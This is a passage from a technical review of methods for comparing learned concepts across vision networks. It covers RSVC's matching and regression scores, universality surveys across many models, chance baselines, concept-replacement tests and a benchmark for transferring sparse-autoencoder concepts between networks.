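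Longon and colleagues demonstrated the effect with small networks that compressed 64 features into 32 neurons and then reconstructed them. Two of these networks, trained from different random starts, each represented nearly all 64 features, but for almost every neuron, the best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. Longon and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the resulting concepts instead of the neurons. This raised the matching score close to its maximum of 1. Two networks could therefore have exactly the same features even if 92% of the neurons in a layer had no good match, as in conv4.

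The results for full-sized networks are more mixed. Longon and colleagues compared a pair of ResNet-50s and a pair of vision transformers, at one intermediate and one deep layer each. Replacing neurons with autoencoder concepts in both networks of a pair raised the matching score in three of the four layers and lowered it in the intermediate layer of the ResNet-50. It lowered the regression score in all four. Longon and colleagues attribute the decreases to the autoencoders' reconstruction errors, which probably harm both scores. They think the matching score usually rises anyway because neurons match so badly to begin with.

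In those three layers, the gap between matching and regression is smaller for concepts than for neurons from the same networks, so its size depends on the dictionaries as well as on the networks. Longon and colleagues did not report results for the regression RSVC uses, which predicts concepts from neurons. They did predict neurons from concepts, which generally worked better than predicting neurons from neurons.

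### The same concepts scored twice

Kondapaneni and colleagues used RSVC to compare four pairs of networks. In two pairs, the networks differ clearly in ImageNet accuracy: a ResNet-18 (70.6%) and a ResNet-50 (79.8%), and a small transformer, ViT-S (81.3%), and a large one, ViT-L (85.8%). In the other two, the networks are about equally accurate: the ResNet-50 and the ViT-S, and the DINO and MAE transformers, both fine-tuned on bird photographs.

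Kondapaneni and colleagues plotted MCS against the regression score for the concepts in the last layer before the classifier. The regression score is higher for most concepts, which is consistent with MCS being a noisy lower bound. Concepts with a high MCS also tend to have a high regression score. The paper does not report the share of concepts for which MCS is higher, the average gap between the scores or the strength of their correlation.

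To make the comparison fairer, they changed their usual procedure for this plot and computed both scores on the networks' training images. They scored each of the five lasso fits on data it had not used and averaged the five scores, instead of averaging the fits' weights. Fitting noise therefore does not raise the regression's score.

MCS keeps a small advantage because it picks the best partner on the same patches used to compute its score. Longon and colleagues avoid this in their semi-matching by choosing partners on one part of the images and measuring the correlations on the rest. Doing the same for RSVC would lower MCS, which would strengthen the pattern in the plot, and might also move some of the points now below the line.

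For the DINO and MAE networks, regression scores average 0.80 in the last layer. In a separate comparison of all their layers, the mean maximum concept similarity (MMCS) ranges from about 0.3 to about 0.5. The average gap between the two scores in the last layer is therefore probably around 0.3 or more. The scores come from different images, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because the regression had to predict concepts on new images, which is harder.

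That gap may come partly from differences between the dictionaries and partly from the linear map's ability to assemble a concept from parts that the other network never combines. Kondapaneni and colleagues give an example, a ResNet-50 concept for volleyball players in action near the net. To predict it, the lasso relied most on three neurons of the ResNet-18. One responds to the edges of nets and to balls high in the air, another to athletes in indoor gyms, and the third to close-ups of nets with hands or arms in the frame. The prediction fell short, and they present the concept as one that the ResNet-18 does not have. If those neurons had matched parts of the concept slightly better, the same weighted sum might have scored 0.9, and the concept would have looked shared.

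### Which layers resemble which

Kondapaneni and colleagues also used MMCS to compare many layers of one network with many of the other. In all four pairs of networks, similarity is highest between early layers, falls with depth and rises slightly towards the end. They suggest that the networks organise information more similarly again as they approach a decision.

The fall with depth is probably real. Li and colleagues found it from conv1 to conv4 using single neurons, and Kapoor and colleagues found it using three kinds of map and no dictionaries. Without those results, we might suspect that the concept extraction caused the fall, since ten concepts can capture more of an early ResNet layer with 64 channels than of a late one with 2,048. The rise at the end has weaker support. More neurons have a good match in conv5 than in conv4, but Kapoor and colleagues describe a consistent decline.

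The score can also help find corresponding layers. Between the ResNet-18 and the ResNet-50, similar layers sit at about the same relative depth. Scores are higher just after a residual block (one of the groups of layers that make up a ResNet) than inside one. The correspondence is less precise between the transformers, where layers 4 to 9 of the ViT-S resemble layers 5 to 20 of the ViT-L as a group. Kapoor and colleagues found that rotations and a form of one-to-one matching also revealed consistent relationships between the layers of different convolutional networks, so finding corresponding layers doesn't depend on RSVC's dictionaries.

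Relative depth doesn't reliably predict which layers of two different architectures are most similar. Layers 0 to 25 of the ResNet-50, about half of those compared, are most similar to layers 0 to 3 of the ViT-S, or a third of its layers. Early transformer layers therefore correspond to relatively later ResNet layers. Kondapaneni and colleagues note that earlier research had found the same shift.

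DINO and MAE have the same architecture, but their most similar layers aren't at the same depth either. The first three layers of DINO resemble the first eight of MAE, and similarity then falls in DINO's deeper layers. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that the difference between supervised and self-supervised training may be responsible. That explanation doesn't fit very well, because both methods pretrain without labels and both networks were then fine-tuned on the same labelled bird images.

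Low values in these comparisons are weak evidence of similarity. In the pairs that include a transformer, the lowest MMCS values are around 0.2 to 0.3, close to the chance level of about 0.22 for 50 independent images, so some pairs of layers may have no similarity beyond chance. Since the chance level is roughly the same for every pair of layers, the difference between high and low values is more reliable than the values themselves.

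### How far the regression scores fall short of their ceiling

In the last layers of the four pairs, most concepts have regression scores (CMCS) above about 0.6. The ResNets have a longer tail of low scores than the transformers. The same-model scores (SMCS) are clearly higher, so differences between the networks account for much of the shortfall in CMCS.

This doesn't hold for every concept. Some concepts in the transformers are hard to predict even from the transformer's own activations.

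A test by Kapoor and colleagues suggests one possible reason. They randomly rotated the axes of one network and repeated the one-to-one matching. The score almost always fell in the convolutional networks. For two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, the lowest score in any layer dropped from 0.225 to 0.143. The original neurons must therefore be special directions that partly reappear across training runs. The rotation made no noticeable difference in the transformers. If a transformer's neurons are no more special than random directions, a concept will tend to spread over many of them. The lasso penalty could then make both CMCS and SMCS too low.

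Kondapaneni and colleagues give average regression scores only for the fine-tuned transformers. The average is 0.80 for DINO and MAE and 0.89 for two DINO networks. The difference is larger in terms of variance, since a linear prediction leaves 36% of a concept's variance unexplained at a correlation of 0.80 and 21% at 0.89. The layers of the two DINO networks also match better than those of DINO and MAE when compared using the correlation score.

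The ordering is believable because both comparisons used the same settings and the DINO–MAE average stayed the same with another seed. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning seed matters less than the pretrained weights. They did not report comparing two MAE networks, though, so 0.89 may not be typical of a change of seed.

Even a high average is not evidence that two networks share whatever makes them accurate. Kapoor and colleagues tracked pairs of networks during training and found that most of their eventual similarity, measured with rotations, was present after the first pass through the data, when accuracy was still well below its peak. This fits the waterbird experiment, in which two networks of different accuracy had mostly similar concepts.

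### What survives a change of settings

The number of concepts directly affects the scores. Increasing it from 5 to 20 adds a disproportionate number of concepts with low regression scores, so a count of unique concepts partly reflects the size of the dictionary.

A larger dictionary also has an opposite effect on the correlation score, because chance matches improve with more candidates. It could therefore lower the average regression score while helping to keep MMCS high. Kondapaneni and colleagues did not publish the same test for MMCS, so we don't know which effect on it is stronger.

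Raising the penalty λ from 0.1 to 0.5 sets more weights to zero and lowers the regression scores. Such an effect can be sudden. In the older experiment by Li and colleagues, the conv1 error hardly changed when the penalty went from zero to 0.001 (0.170 and 0.172), but it jumped to 0.484 at 0.01. Their penalty is on a different scale from RSVC's, so these numbers don't apply to RSVC. Still, a particular CMCS value is more reliable if a slightly weaker penalty gives nearly the same one.

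Reconstruction error differs greatly between models. In the last layer it is 191.0 for DINO and 656.5 for MAE, but the regression score averages 0.80 in both directions. This is mildly reassuring, because the uneven errors did not produce a visible imbalance between the two directions. However, the errors depend on the scale of the activations, and two opposing effects could have cancelled out.

Comparing a pair of ResNets with a pair of transformers is riskier. The errors for ViT-S and ViT-L are several times those for the two ResNets. The two families also need different factorisations and different ways of reading the activations. The longer tail of low scores in the ResNets may be due more to these choices than to the networks.

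The choice of images also affects the score. Kapoor and colleagues repeated their comparison on 17 altered sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. Early layers stayed about as similar between networks as before, but deep layers became less similar. A deep-layer score measured on one kind of image could therefore be lower on another.

These changes alter the absolute values of both scores and the counts of unique concepts. The decline of similarity with depth remains, since it also appears without dictionaries and in other networks. DINO and MAE will probably still differ more from each other than two DINO networks do, because any change of settings would affect both comparisons. Regression will probably still give higher scores than matching in most cases, but the size of that advantage could easily change with a different dictionary or penalty.

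## Surveys of many vision models

If a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 share a concept, we can't tell from that pair alone whether the concept appears in almost every vision network or only in ResNets. Two large surveys help, one based on matching and the other on regression. Neither uses RSVC's exact formulas, but they differ from each other in much the same way as RSVC's two scores do.

### Matching dimensions across 162 models

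Mahner and colleagues ran 162 vision models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, on 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, with 12 of each.

Instead of factorising activations, they factorised the similarities between images. For each model, they took the activations in the last layer before the output, measured the distance between every two images, and converted it to a similarity:

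similarity of images i and j = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

The constant σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Images with identical activations have a similarity of 1, and very different images have a similarity near 0. Mahner and colleagues then searched for a table L of non-negative numbers, with one row per image and 50 columns, that satisfies

similarity matrix ≈ L × (L transposed)

Each column is a dimension, and its entries are the images' loadings. If two images have loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on a dimension for animals, that dimension contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to their similarity.

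L resembles RSVC's table of concept coefficients but has no accompanying concept vectors. Because similarities are never negative, the same factorisation works for ResNets and transformers, whereas RSVC needs a different one for each.

Mahner and colleagues compared each pair of models by calculating the squared cosine between every column of one table and every column of the other, then using the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing. A dimension's universality is its average score across the 161 other models. Squaring makes the scores look low, since a cosine of 0.7 becomes 0.49. It also makes splits easy to interpret, because when a dimension splits into non-overlapping parts, its squared cosine with each part is that part's share of the energy. An even split in two therefore gives 0.5, and the one-to-one pairing matches one of the halves with an unrelated dimension.

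Two columns of non-negative numbers always have a positive cosine if they overlap at all, so the score needs a baseline. Mahner and colleagues shuffled the images in one model's table, repeated the pairing and recorded the scores. They did this 1,000 times and took the 95th percentile, a, as the threshold for each dimension. The adjusted score is

(score − a) / (1 − a)

with negative values set to zero. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44. The adjustment doesn't remove chance completely. About 5% of unrelated comparisons still exceed the threshold, and no negative values cancel them out. Random noise scored 0.030 on average.

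They also estimated a ceiling by factorising each model's similarity matrix five times from different random starting points. The median agreement between these runs was 0.84, after the same adjustment. This ceiling is generous because only the factorisation varied. Retraining the same architecture would probably give lower agreement.

The adjusted scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of the median ceiling. Even the least stable dimension had a ceiling of 0.23, so unstable factorisation alone can't explain the scores near zero. The score of 0.54 is harder to interpret because it is an average. The dimension might have a near-perfect match in about half of the models, or a mediocre one in all of them.

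### What the shared dimensions contain

Mahner and colleagues selected 1,059 representative dimensions and showed people the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each. Participants chose whether the photographs shared an object or idea, a visual property such as colour, both, or neither. The majority label was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, the majority label was an object or idea, alone or together with a visual property. The labels are somewhat noisy, because when the researchers divided the raters into two groups, the groups' majority labels typically agreed in only 57% of the divisions.

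Mahner and colleagues tested whether model-specific dimensions matter by removing each dimension in turn and measuring how much worse the remaining ones explained the model's similarity matrix. The loss had almost no correlation with universality (0.01), so dimensions that other models lack and that people can't name matter as much to a model's similarity structure as the universal ones. For RSVC, this suggests that we shouldn't dismiss a concept with a low score as noise merely because its pictures make no sense.

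The universal dimensions mostly distinguish kinds of object. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation in loadings was between categories. In the least universal tenth, about 71% was within categories, such as between photographs of the same kind of object. RSVC compares networks one class at a time, which removes the differences between classes. Its scores may therefore depend more on the within-category variation that Mahner and colleagues found to be model-specific. But the analogy is imperfect, because RSVC uses patches, and a patch of sky differs from a patch of bird even within one photograph.

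Mahner and colleagues tried to measure universality within categories directly, using the 12 photographs in each category. The scores were almost the same as with shuffled images. The researchers attribute this to the small number of photographs, so the result isn't evidence that models share nothing within a category.

### Predicting dimensions from other networks

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) used regression to survey more than 200,000 dimensions in three sets of trained networks: 20 ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting weights, 19 networks with different architectures, and nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks.

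A dimension here is a principal component, one of a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Chen and Bonner computed each layer's principal components from 72,128 photographs and kept all of them. They then used ridge regression on 872 photographs to predict each component from another network's activations, testing every prediction on photographs left out of the fit. A dimension's universality is the median correlation between its predicted and actual values across all the other networks in the set.

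The scores ranged from about 0 to about 1, with most dimensions near 0. This was true even of the 20 ResNet-18s with the same architecture, task and training data. But every set contained a small group of dimensions that the other networks predicted very well.

Chen and Bonner's finding that most dimensions are idiosyncratic is weaker than it sounds, because they counted every component, including many along which the activations hardly vary. Components with more variation tended to be more universal, though even the top ten of a layer included some with low scores. Some components might also have scored higher with more data, since it is difficult to predict from thousands of neurons with fewer than 872 training photographs.

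The universal dimensions in the later layers were again related to meaning. Chen and Bonner used the 100 most universal dimensions from the last layer before the output in the ResNet-50s to measure similarities between images. These had a correlation of 0.37 with similarities between the images' captions. For the 100 least universal dimensions, the correlation was 0.00.

### What each survey counts as shared

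The two designs would disagree about some dimensions:

| Situation in the other networks | Mahner and colleagues | Chen and Bonner |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension with the same pattern | Shared | Shared |
| The pattern splits evenly between two dimensions | Partly shared, about 0.5 before adjustment | Shared |
| The pattern appears only in an earlier layer | Not shared | Shared |
| The pattern is a weighted sum of unrelated features | Not shared | Shared |

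The third row reflects which layers each survey compared, a choice separate from that between matching and regression. Chen and Bonner predicted each dimension from all the sampled layers of the other network together, while Mahner and colleagues compared layers at the same depth. This may explain why the surveys found different relationships between universality and depth. Chen and Bonner found similar distributions of universality at every depth. In Mahner and colleagues' matching survey, average universality fell from 0.377 in early layers to 0.196 in the last layer before the output, much like the decline that Kondapaneni and colleagues found with MMCS.

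In practice, matching and regression seem to disagree only modestly about individual dimensions. Mahner and colleagues also scored their dimensions with a cross-validated ridge regression, and the rank correlation with the matching scores was 0.82. Chen and Bonner replaced their regression with a one-to-one mapping and report a highly consistent pattern. The two approaches therefore rank dimensions in a similar order, but their values could still differ. For example, a gap of 0.3 between the two scores for every dimension would leave the ranks unchanged.

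The choice between strict pairing and shared partners made even less difference. When Mahner and colleagues let dimensions share partners, as MCS does, 43% of the dimensions on the receiving side were not the best match for any dimension on the other, but the average score rose by only 0.012 and the rank correlation with strict pairing was 0.978. This is reassuring about MMCS, though RSVC uses ten concepts per class instead of 50 for the whole image collection.

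Both surveys also found that the shared dimensions either predict brain activity or are easier to predict from it. Mahner and colleagues used recordings from macaques, and Chen and Bonner used brain scans of people. An artefact of one score would be unlikely to produce this result in both surveys.

### If concepts are curved

Both of RSVC's scores depend on the assumption that a concept is a direction. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Beyond Scalars*. They define a concept as a non-linear manifold, a region of activation space that can curve, and compare four vision transformers concept by concept.

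As an artificial example, suppose two networks process photographs of a car taken equally often from every angle. In both networks, a car at angle θ has the activations (cos θ, sin θ), so the photographs form the same ring in activation space. Each network's dictionary has four concept vectors spaced 90 degrees apart, but the second network's vectors are rotated 45 degrees from the first's. A concept's coefficient is the activation's component along its vector, or zero if that component is negative.

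Each concept then covers half of the ring, centred on a different view of the car. The correlation between a concept and its best match in the other dictionary is only 0.59, although the networks are identical and the dictionaries differ only in where they divide the ring. A linear map from the other network's neurons predicts the concept with a correlation of 0.92.

The linear map can also fail. Suppose the concept is "car", which covers the whole ring, and all other objects lie at the centre. The two groups are easy to tell apart, but the best linear prediction of "car" from these two neurons is a constant, because each neuron is as often positive as negative on the ring. RSVC would not detect this failure, because its dictionaries contain only directions and "car" would never be one of the concepts it predicts.

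*Beyond Scalars* tests whether curved regions describe real networks better, on the assumption that neighbouring representations should agree most. It compares the curved concepts with single directions from principal component analysis, flat subspaces with several dimensions, and round clusters. These alternatives equalled the curved concepts only for individual models. The gap was larger for the class token, the part of a transformer that RSVC uses. However, the comparison did not include NMF, and agreement between neighbours doesn't directly measure how much RSVC's scores would change.

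Other evidence favours directions. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on many models and compared the similarities between items in the original activations and in the sparse features. The sparse features typically agreed better across models. If shared structure were mostly curved, we might expect a linear dictionary to lose some of it and lower the agreement. But agreement could rise overall even if some concepts were curved, so the two results don't contradict each other.

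### Directions that hold only within one kind of image

A concept can also be linear within each kind of image but point in a different direction for each kind. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tests this in 46 vision models. Its ten concepts include the changes from two to three, clean to dirty, and young to old. Each concept appears in several visually different settings, called regimes. For the change from two to three, the regimes are handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

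Within each regime, they paired images that differ in the concept but have activations as close as possible, such as a handwritten 2 and a similar handwritten 3. Subtracting one image's activations from the other's gives a difference vector for each pair. If the concept has a consistent direction, each difference vector should have a high cosine similarity with the average of the others. To test a second regime, they compared its difference vectors with the average from the first.

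Within a regime, the cosines were significantly above those of random pairs in 99.1% of tests. Between regimes, this was true in only 52.2%. The results varied greatly by concept:

| Change | Above baseline within a regime | Above baseline between regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |

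In one transformer trained on labelled images, the cosines for the change from two to three were between 0.45 and 0.59 within each regime, but they were indistinguishable from the baseline in eight of the 12 comparisons between regimes. In a CLIP model, which learns from images with captions, the cosines between regimes were above the baseline in all 12 comparisons but were only 0.08 to 0.29, so a result can be significant even when the shared direction is very weak.

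RSVC fits a new dictionary and new linear maps for every class. Sonthalia and colleagues did not compare networks with each other, so the implications for RSVC are an inference, but a simple example shows the risk. Suppose network 1 has one neuron for dirt, while network 2 uses neuron x for dirt in kitchens and neuron y for dirt on carpets. In each setting, the other neuron in network 2 varies independently. All the neurons have the same variance.

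| Map from network 2 to network 1's dirt neuron | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fitted and tested on kitchens | 1 |
| Fitted and tested on carpets | 1 |
| One map fitted to both together | 0.71 |
| Fitted on kitchens, tested on carpets | 0 |

Only network 1 has a general concept of dirt, but the networks look identical when each class has its own map. A high average CMCS over 1,000 classes therefore doesn't show that one network's concepts translate into the other's in the same way for every class, because the 1,000 maps could be unrelated. MMCS has the same limitation because it also compares concepts within one class.

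Fitting by class is still reasonable if the question is whether network 2 represents dirt in kitchens. A single map for all classes would give a lower score, and we might wrongly conclude that network 2 doesn't. To find out whether a concept such as wheels is general, we could fit a map on one class that contains it, such as cars, and test the map on another, such as lorries. This test would be most informative for networks trained on labels, which Sonthalia and colleagues found to be more fragmented than CLIP models.

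In the surveys by Mahner and colleagues and by Chen and Bonner, each dimension covers the whole image collection, whereas RSVC compares concepts within each class. If a network encodes dirt differently in kitchens and on carpets, the surveys may count two model-specific dimensions where RSVC finds a shared concept in each class.

### Adding baselines to RSVC's scores

Mahner and colleagues adjusted every score for chance by shuffling. RSVC does not adjust for chance, but Gröger and colleagues give a general version of the shuffling procedure that would work for both of RSVC's scores.

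The correction can change conclusions. In 204 pairs of vision and language models, raw CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability, which seemed to show that better models become more alike. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45. Width and depth had both inflated the raw scores, depth because deeper models offer more layers from which to pick the best match. For a measure based only on which images are each other's nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

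Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute such conflicting results to differences in how strict the measures are. Images can have the same neighbours in two models even when not all the distances between images match. Similarly, a calibrated MMCS near zero would be compatible with a high regression score, because one-to-one correspondence is a stricter requirement than linear prediction.

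For the correlation score, we have to shuffle network 2's coefficients before taking the maximum, because Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each comparison separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result. After each shuffle, we would recompute the whole table of correlations and take the best match again. If we also searched 800 pairs of layers for the most similar pair, we would have to repeat that search after each shuffle.

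The procedure also assumes that the shuffled items are interchangeable, but patches from the same photograph are not. It would be better to shuffle whole photographs within a class, keeping each one's 16 patches together and in order. Two sky concepts would still correlate after this shuffling because sky is usually at the top, so the calibrated score would count only the agreement beyond this common layout.

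We can estimate the effect if we ignore layout and treat 50 photographs as independent. The best of ten unrelated matches exceeds about 0.37 one time in 20. With that threshold, an MCS of 0.5 becomes 0.21 and an MCS of 0.8 becomes 0.68. For an average over many classes, the threshold is close to the mean chance level of 0.22, so an MMCS of 0.3 becomes 0.10 and an MMCS of 0.5 becomes 0.36. The ranking of these values doesn't change, but it is now clearer that an MMCS of 0.3 is weak evidence.

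The regression score needs less correction, since its expected value for an unrelated concept is already about zero on new images. Individual concepts still need a threshold, because with 50 independent test photographs, an unrelated prediction scores above about 0.24 one time in 20. Refitting the lasso for 200 shuffles would extend the 2.5-hour computation to about three weeks. Keeping the fitted maps and shuffling only the test photographs is much faster because it requires no new fits.

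Shuffling doesn't remove every effect of width. A wider network may contain more information about the other's concepts, and Bangachev and colleagues argue that wider networks also have more room to keep their features apart, which makes the networks actually more similar. Both effects remain in the score, as they should if we want to know how similar the networks are, but it would be a mistake to attribute them to better training.

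A score above the permutation baseline does not show that training produced the similarity. Mahner and colleagues compared untrained networks with each other and found an average universality of 0.223, slightly higher than the 0.196 among trained ones. Random filters applied to the same photographs produce some of the same patterns. But when the untrained networks were compared with the trained ones, they scored only 0.047, not far above random noise. An untrained copy of one network would therefore be a useful second baseline for RSVC, because it keeps the architecture and photographs the same and removes only what the network has learned.

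SMCS already serves as a ceiling for regression. Matching repeated extractions from the same network would provide a ceiling for MMCS, like the 0.84 in the matching survey.

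## What happens when one network's concepts are replaced

The correlation is calculated over every patch, including those that don't affect the network's decision. Suppose network 2's activations predict network 1's tail concept well on patches that show a tail, but badly on patches of branches and leaves. The bad predictions lower the correlation, but network 1 might recognise bluejays just as well with the predicted coefficients as with its own. To test this, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced network 1's coefficients with the predicted ones and measured how much its output changed.

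### How much a concept contributes to a decision

Some concepts hardly affect the output, so the test needs a measure of importance. Kondapaneni and colleagues use concept integrated gradients, which Fel and colleagues adapted from a method for pixels. The gradient of a class's output with respect to a concept coefficient is the rate at which the output rises as the coefficient rises. The gradient at a single point can mislead. If a network is already 99% sure of "bluejay" because of the tail, a little more tail changes almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero even though the tail decided the matter. The remedy is to start with all coefficients at zero, raise them in steps to their actual values, and average the gradient along the way:

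importance of a concept on a patch = its coefficient × its average gradient along the path

Kondapaneni and colleagues take 30 steps and end up with one importance value for each concept in each class.

In a ResNet, only a linear classifier follows the last layer, so the gradient of a class score (before the conversion to probabilities) is the same everywhere on the path, and a concept's importance is its coefficient times a constant. In the three-neuron layer from the first section, the tail concept is (4, 0, 1), the sky concept is (0, 3, 1), and a patch has coefficients 2 and 1. If the classifier's weights for "bluejay" are (0.5, 0.1, 0), each unit of tail adds 2 to the bluejay score and each unit of sky adds 0.3. The importance is therefore 4 for the tail and 0.3 for the sky, which add up to the patch's score of 4.3.

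Many of the ResNet concepts with low regression scores (CMCS) have little importance, which makes those low scores less worrying. But in every pair of networks except DINO and MAE, several concepts with low or medium scores have medium or high importance. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that most of the difference in behaviour comes from concepts with medium scores and medium importance, and that some networks also have a few important concepts that the other network lacks.

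In ResNets, more important concepts tend to be easier to predict from the network's own activations. Some important transformer concepts are hard to predict even from the transformer's own activations, so a low CMCS for one of them may be due to the linear map.

### Replacing one column of coefficients

The replacement test takes network 1's concepts one at a time. For concept i, the procedure is:

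1. Copy network 1's table of coefficients, U1.
2. Overwrite column i with the coefficients predicted from network 2's activations, and leave the other nine columns alone.
3. Multiply the altered table by network 1's concept vectors, W1, to rebuild the activations.
4. Run network 1's classifier on the rebuilt activations to get a score for every class.
5. Record the class with the highest score as the prediction.

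As a baseline, Kondapaneni and colleagues then repeat the procedure with coefficients predicted from network 1's own activations, and compare the two results. The lasso shrinks its predictions toward the average, so a comparison with the true coefficients would attribute errors to network 2 that occur in any lasso prediction.

They compare the two versions by the distance between the rebuilt activations, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs, and the share of cases in which both versions predict the same class. The KL divergence is zero if both versions give every class the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities move apart.

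Suppose we test one patch and the only other class is "magpie", with classifier weights (0.3, 0.1, 0). The tail's true coefficient is 2. The prediction is 1.9 from network 1's own activations and 1.1 from network 2's. The two predictions for the sky also differ by 0.8.

| Replaced concept | Distance between rebuilt activations | Probability of "bluejay" | KL divergence | Same predicted class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
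| Tail | 3.30 | Falls from 0.82 to 0.71 | 0.034 | Yes |
| Sky | 2.53 | No change | 0 | Yes |

The sky contributes equally to both classes, so an error there changes the activations a lot without changing the output. An error in the tail lowers the network's confidence, but not enough to change the predicted class.

Across the real networks, the activations moved further apart as similarity fell. The KL divergence also rose if the concept was important enough, but a worse prediction of an unimportant concept had no effect on the output. Whether the predicted class changed depended on both similarity and importance. These trends roughly held for all four pairs, though the plots look different for transformers.

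The first trend was almost guaranteed. The two rebuilt versions differ in only one coefficient, so the distance between them on a patch is the difference between the two predictions times the length of the concept vector. The exception for unimportant concepts is also partly built in, at least for ResNets, because importance and the effect of a replacement depend on the same classifier weights. Among important concepts, a lower correlation usually meant a larger change in output. This result is more informative, because the trend would have been weak if the errors had fallen mostly on patches where the concept doesn't matter.

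One example is a ViT-S concept for mixed fruit that includes strawberries. The ResNet-50 predicts it very badly, and replacing it noticeably changes the ViT-S's output. Kondapaneni and colleagues also used the test to filter concepts. Before examining the concepts of the network trained on birds and cars and the one trained only on birds, they discarded the three quarters whose replacement changed the output least.

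For DINO and MAE, the two transformers fine-tuned on birds, correlations dropped less from the same-model prediction to the cross-model one than they did for the other pairs, but outputs changed by about as much. Kondapaneni and colleagues can't tell whether the pretraining or the dataset is responsible, because the other pairs classify ImageNet. The dataset is a plausible cause, since many bird species look alike and a small error may be enough to change the predicted species. Either way, the same drop in correlation can affect the outputs much more in one comparison than in another.

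The test has two limits. It runs the classifier on rebuilt activations, which lack everything the ten concepts leave out, so the network may behave differently than it does on real activations. It also changes only network 1. If the predicted tail works as well as the original, network 2's activations contain the information network 1 needs, but network 2 may not use it.

### The same test for matched concepts

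Kondapaneni and colleagues did not run a replacement test for the correlation score (MCS). The test would be easy to run, but the matched column can't directly replace the original because the two have different units. A coefficient of 3 may be strong in one dictionary and weak in the other. We would first have to fit a slope and a constant that convert network 2's column into network 1's units, preferably on different images from those used for the test.

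Replacing a concept might distort it, as in the example of ears and snouts. Network 1's merged concept has a coefficient of 1 on two ear patches and two snout patches, and 0 on four others. Its best match in network 2 is the ear concept, though the snout concept is equally good. The best conversion of the ear concept gives 1 on the ear patches and 0.33 everywhere else. The replacement would therefore lower the coefficient from 1 to 0.33 on the snout patches and raise it from 0 to 0.33 on the patches that show neither.

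A replacement test would show whether such a mismatch matters. If "dog" remains the top class after the replacement, an MCS of 0.58 is harmless in this case. The baseline should be a second dictionary extracted from network 1, matched and converted in the same way, so that instability in the extraction isn't mistaken for a difference between the networks. It would also be worth replacing all ten columns at once, because several concepts can share a partner under MCS, and replacing them one at a time would not reveal that the partner can't stand in for all of them together.

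### Edits that carry over to another network

Dhimoila and colleagues built a benchmark, InterVenchA, in which they find a useful set of concepts in one network and test whether the corresponding set works in another. The three networks are a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labels; DINOv2, trained on images alone; and SigLIP, trained on images with captions. Each has its own sparse autoencoder. The benchmark scores translation and concept consistency separately.

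Both scores use sparse probes, classifiers that rely on only a few concepts. For the consistency score, the probe is a set of weights on the first network's coefficients, such as 0.9 for concept 12 and 0.4 for concept 340. The benchmark applies the same weights to the coefficients of concepts 12 and 340 in the second network and measures the accuracy. For the translation score, the weights combine concept vectors into a direction in activation space. The benchmark builds the corresponding direction from the second network's vectors and applies it to that network's raw activations, without using the second encoder.

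Two further tests remove concepts. One removes the concepts that a probe uses for facial attributes, then checks that the network can still classify ImageNet images. The other removes the concepts for ten ImageNet classes, then checks classification of the remaining classes. Each test multiplies a score for forgetting by a score for keeping, so scoring 0.5 on both gives only 0.25. The translation score also includes how accurately one network's coefficients rebuild the other's activations and how well a classifier works on the rebuilt activations.

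These are the averages for different training objectives:

| Training of the autoencoders | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Reconstruction and translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Reconstruction and consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| All three | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| CoSAE | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Training for one property therefore does little for the other. The 0.140 is barely above the 0.137 that autoencoders score with no alignment training. Both scores come entirely from the test that uses a classifier on rebuilt activations, and the other four tests give zero. On language models, training for translation gave 0.66 on translation and 0.31 on consistency, while training for consistency gave 0.23 on translation and 0.67 on consistency.

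The benchmark pairs concepts by their number, but separately trained autoencoders number their concepts arbitrarily, so reconstruction alone can score zero even if the ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP have concepts in common. Concept 12 might be a tail in one autoencoder and a car wheel in another, with the matching tail at number 4,071. A probe moved between them would do no better than chance. The benchmark also sets the two removal scores to zero whenever the probe's accuracy is too low, so a probe that fails to transfer gets zero on all three scores.

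MCS ignores how the concepts are numbered, so two dictionaries can have a high MMCS and a consistency score of zero. To compare finished dictionaries fairly, we would have to renumber one of them using the best one-to-one matches between their concepts before running the benchmark.

Dhimoila and colleagues recommend the version called CoSAE (coupled sparse autoencoder). It is trained for translation and consistency on matched pairs, which need to make up only 1% of the training data. On the rest, training only encourages the overall distributions to agree. CoSAE scores the same as a universal sparse autoencoder on translation (0.731) and the same as a crosscoder on consistency (0.794). A crosscoder adds the outputs of both networks' encoders into one shared code, and its consistency depends on that sum, falling to 0.000 when each encoder has to work alone.

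Matching 1% of the data gives better consistency than matching all of it, possibly because matching too much makes each network's concepts less useful. A sparse probe on a network's own coefficients classified ImageNet with 75% accuracy for CoSAE, but only 32% when the consistency objective covered all the data.

With the consistency objective and no translation, the within-network accuracy was zero, but the same kind of probe was 46% accurate after being moved to another network. It's hard to see how a probe could fail on the network it was trained on and work on another, so the score of 0.602 deserves some caution. The main conclusion doesn't depend on that score, because training for translation also left consistency low.

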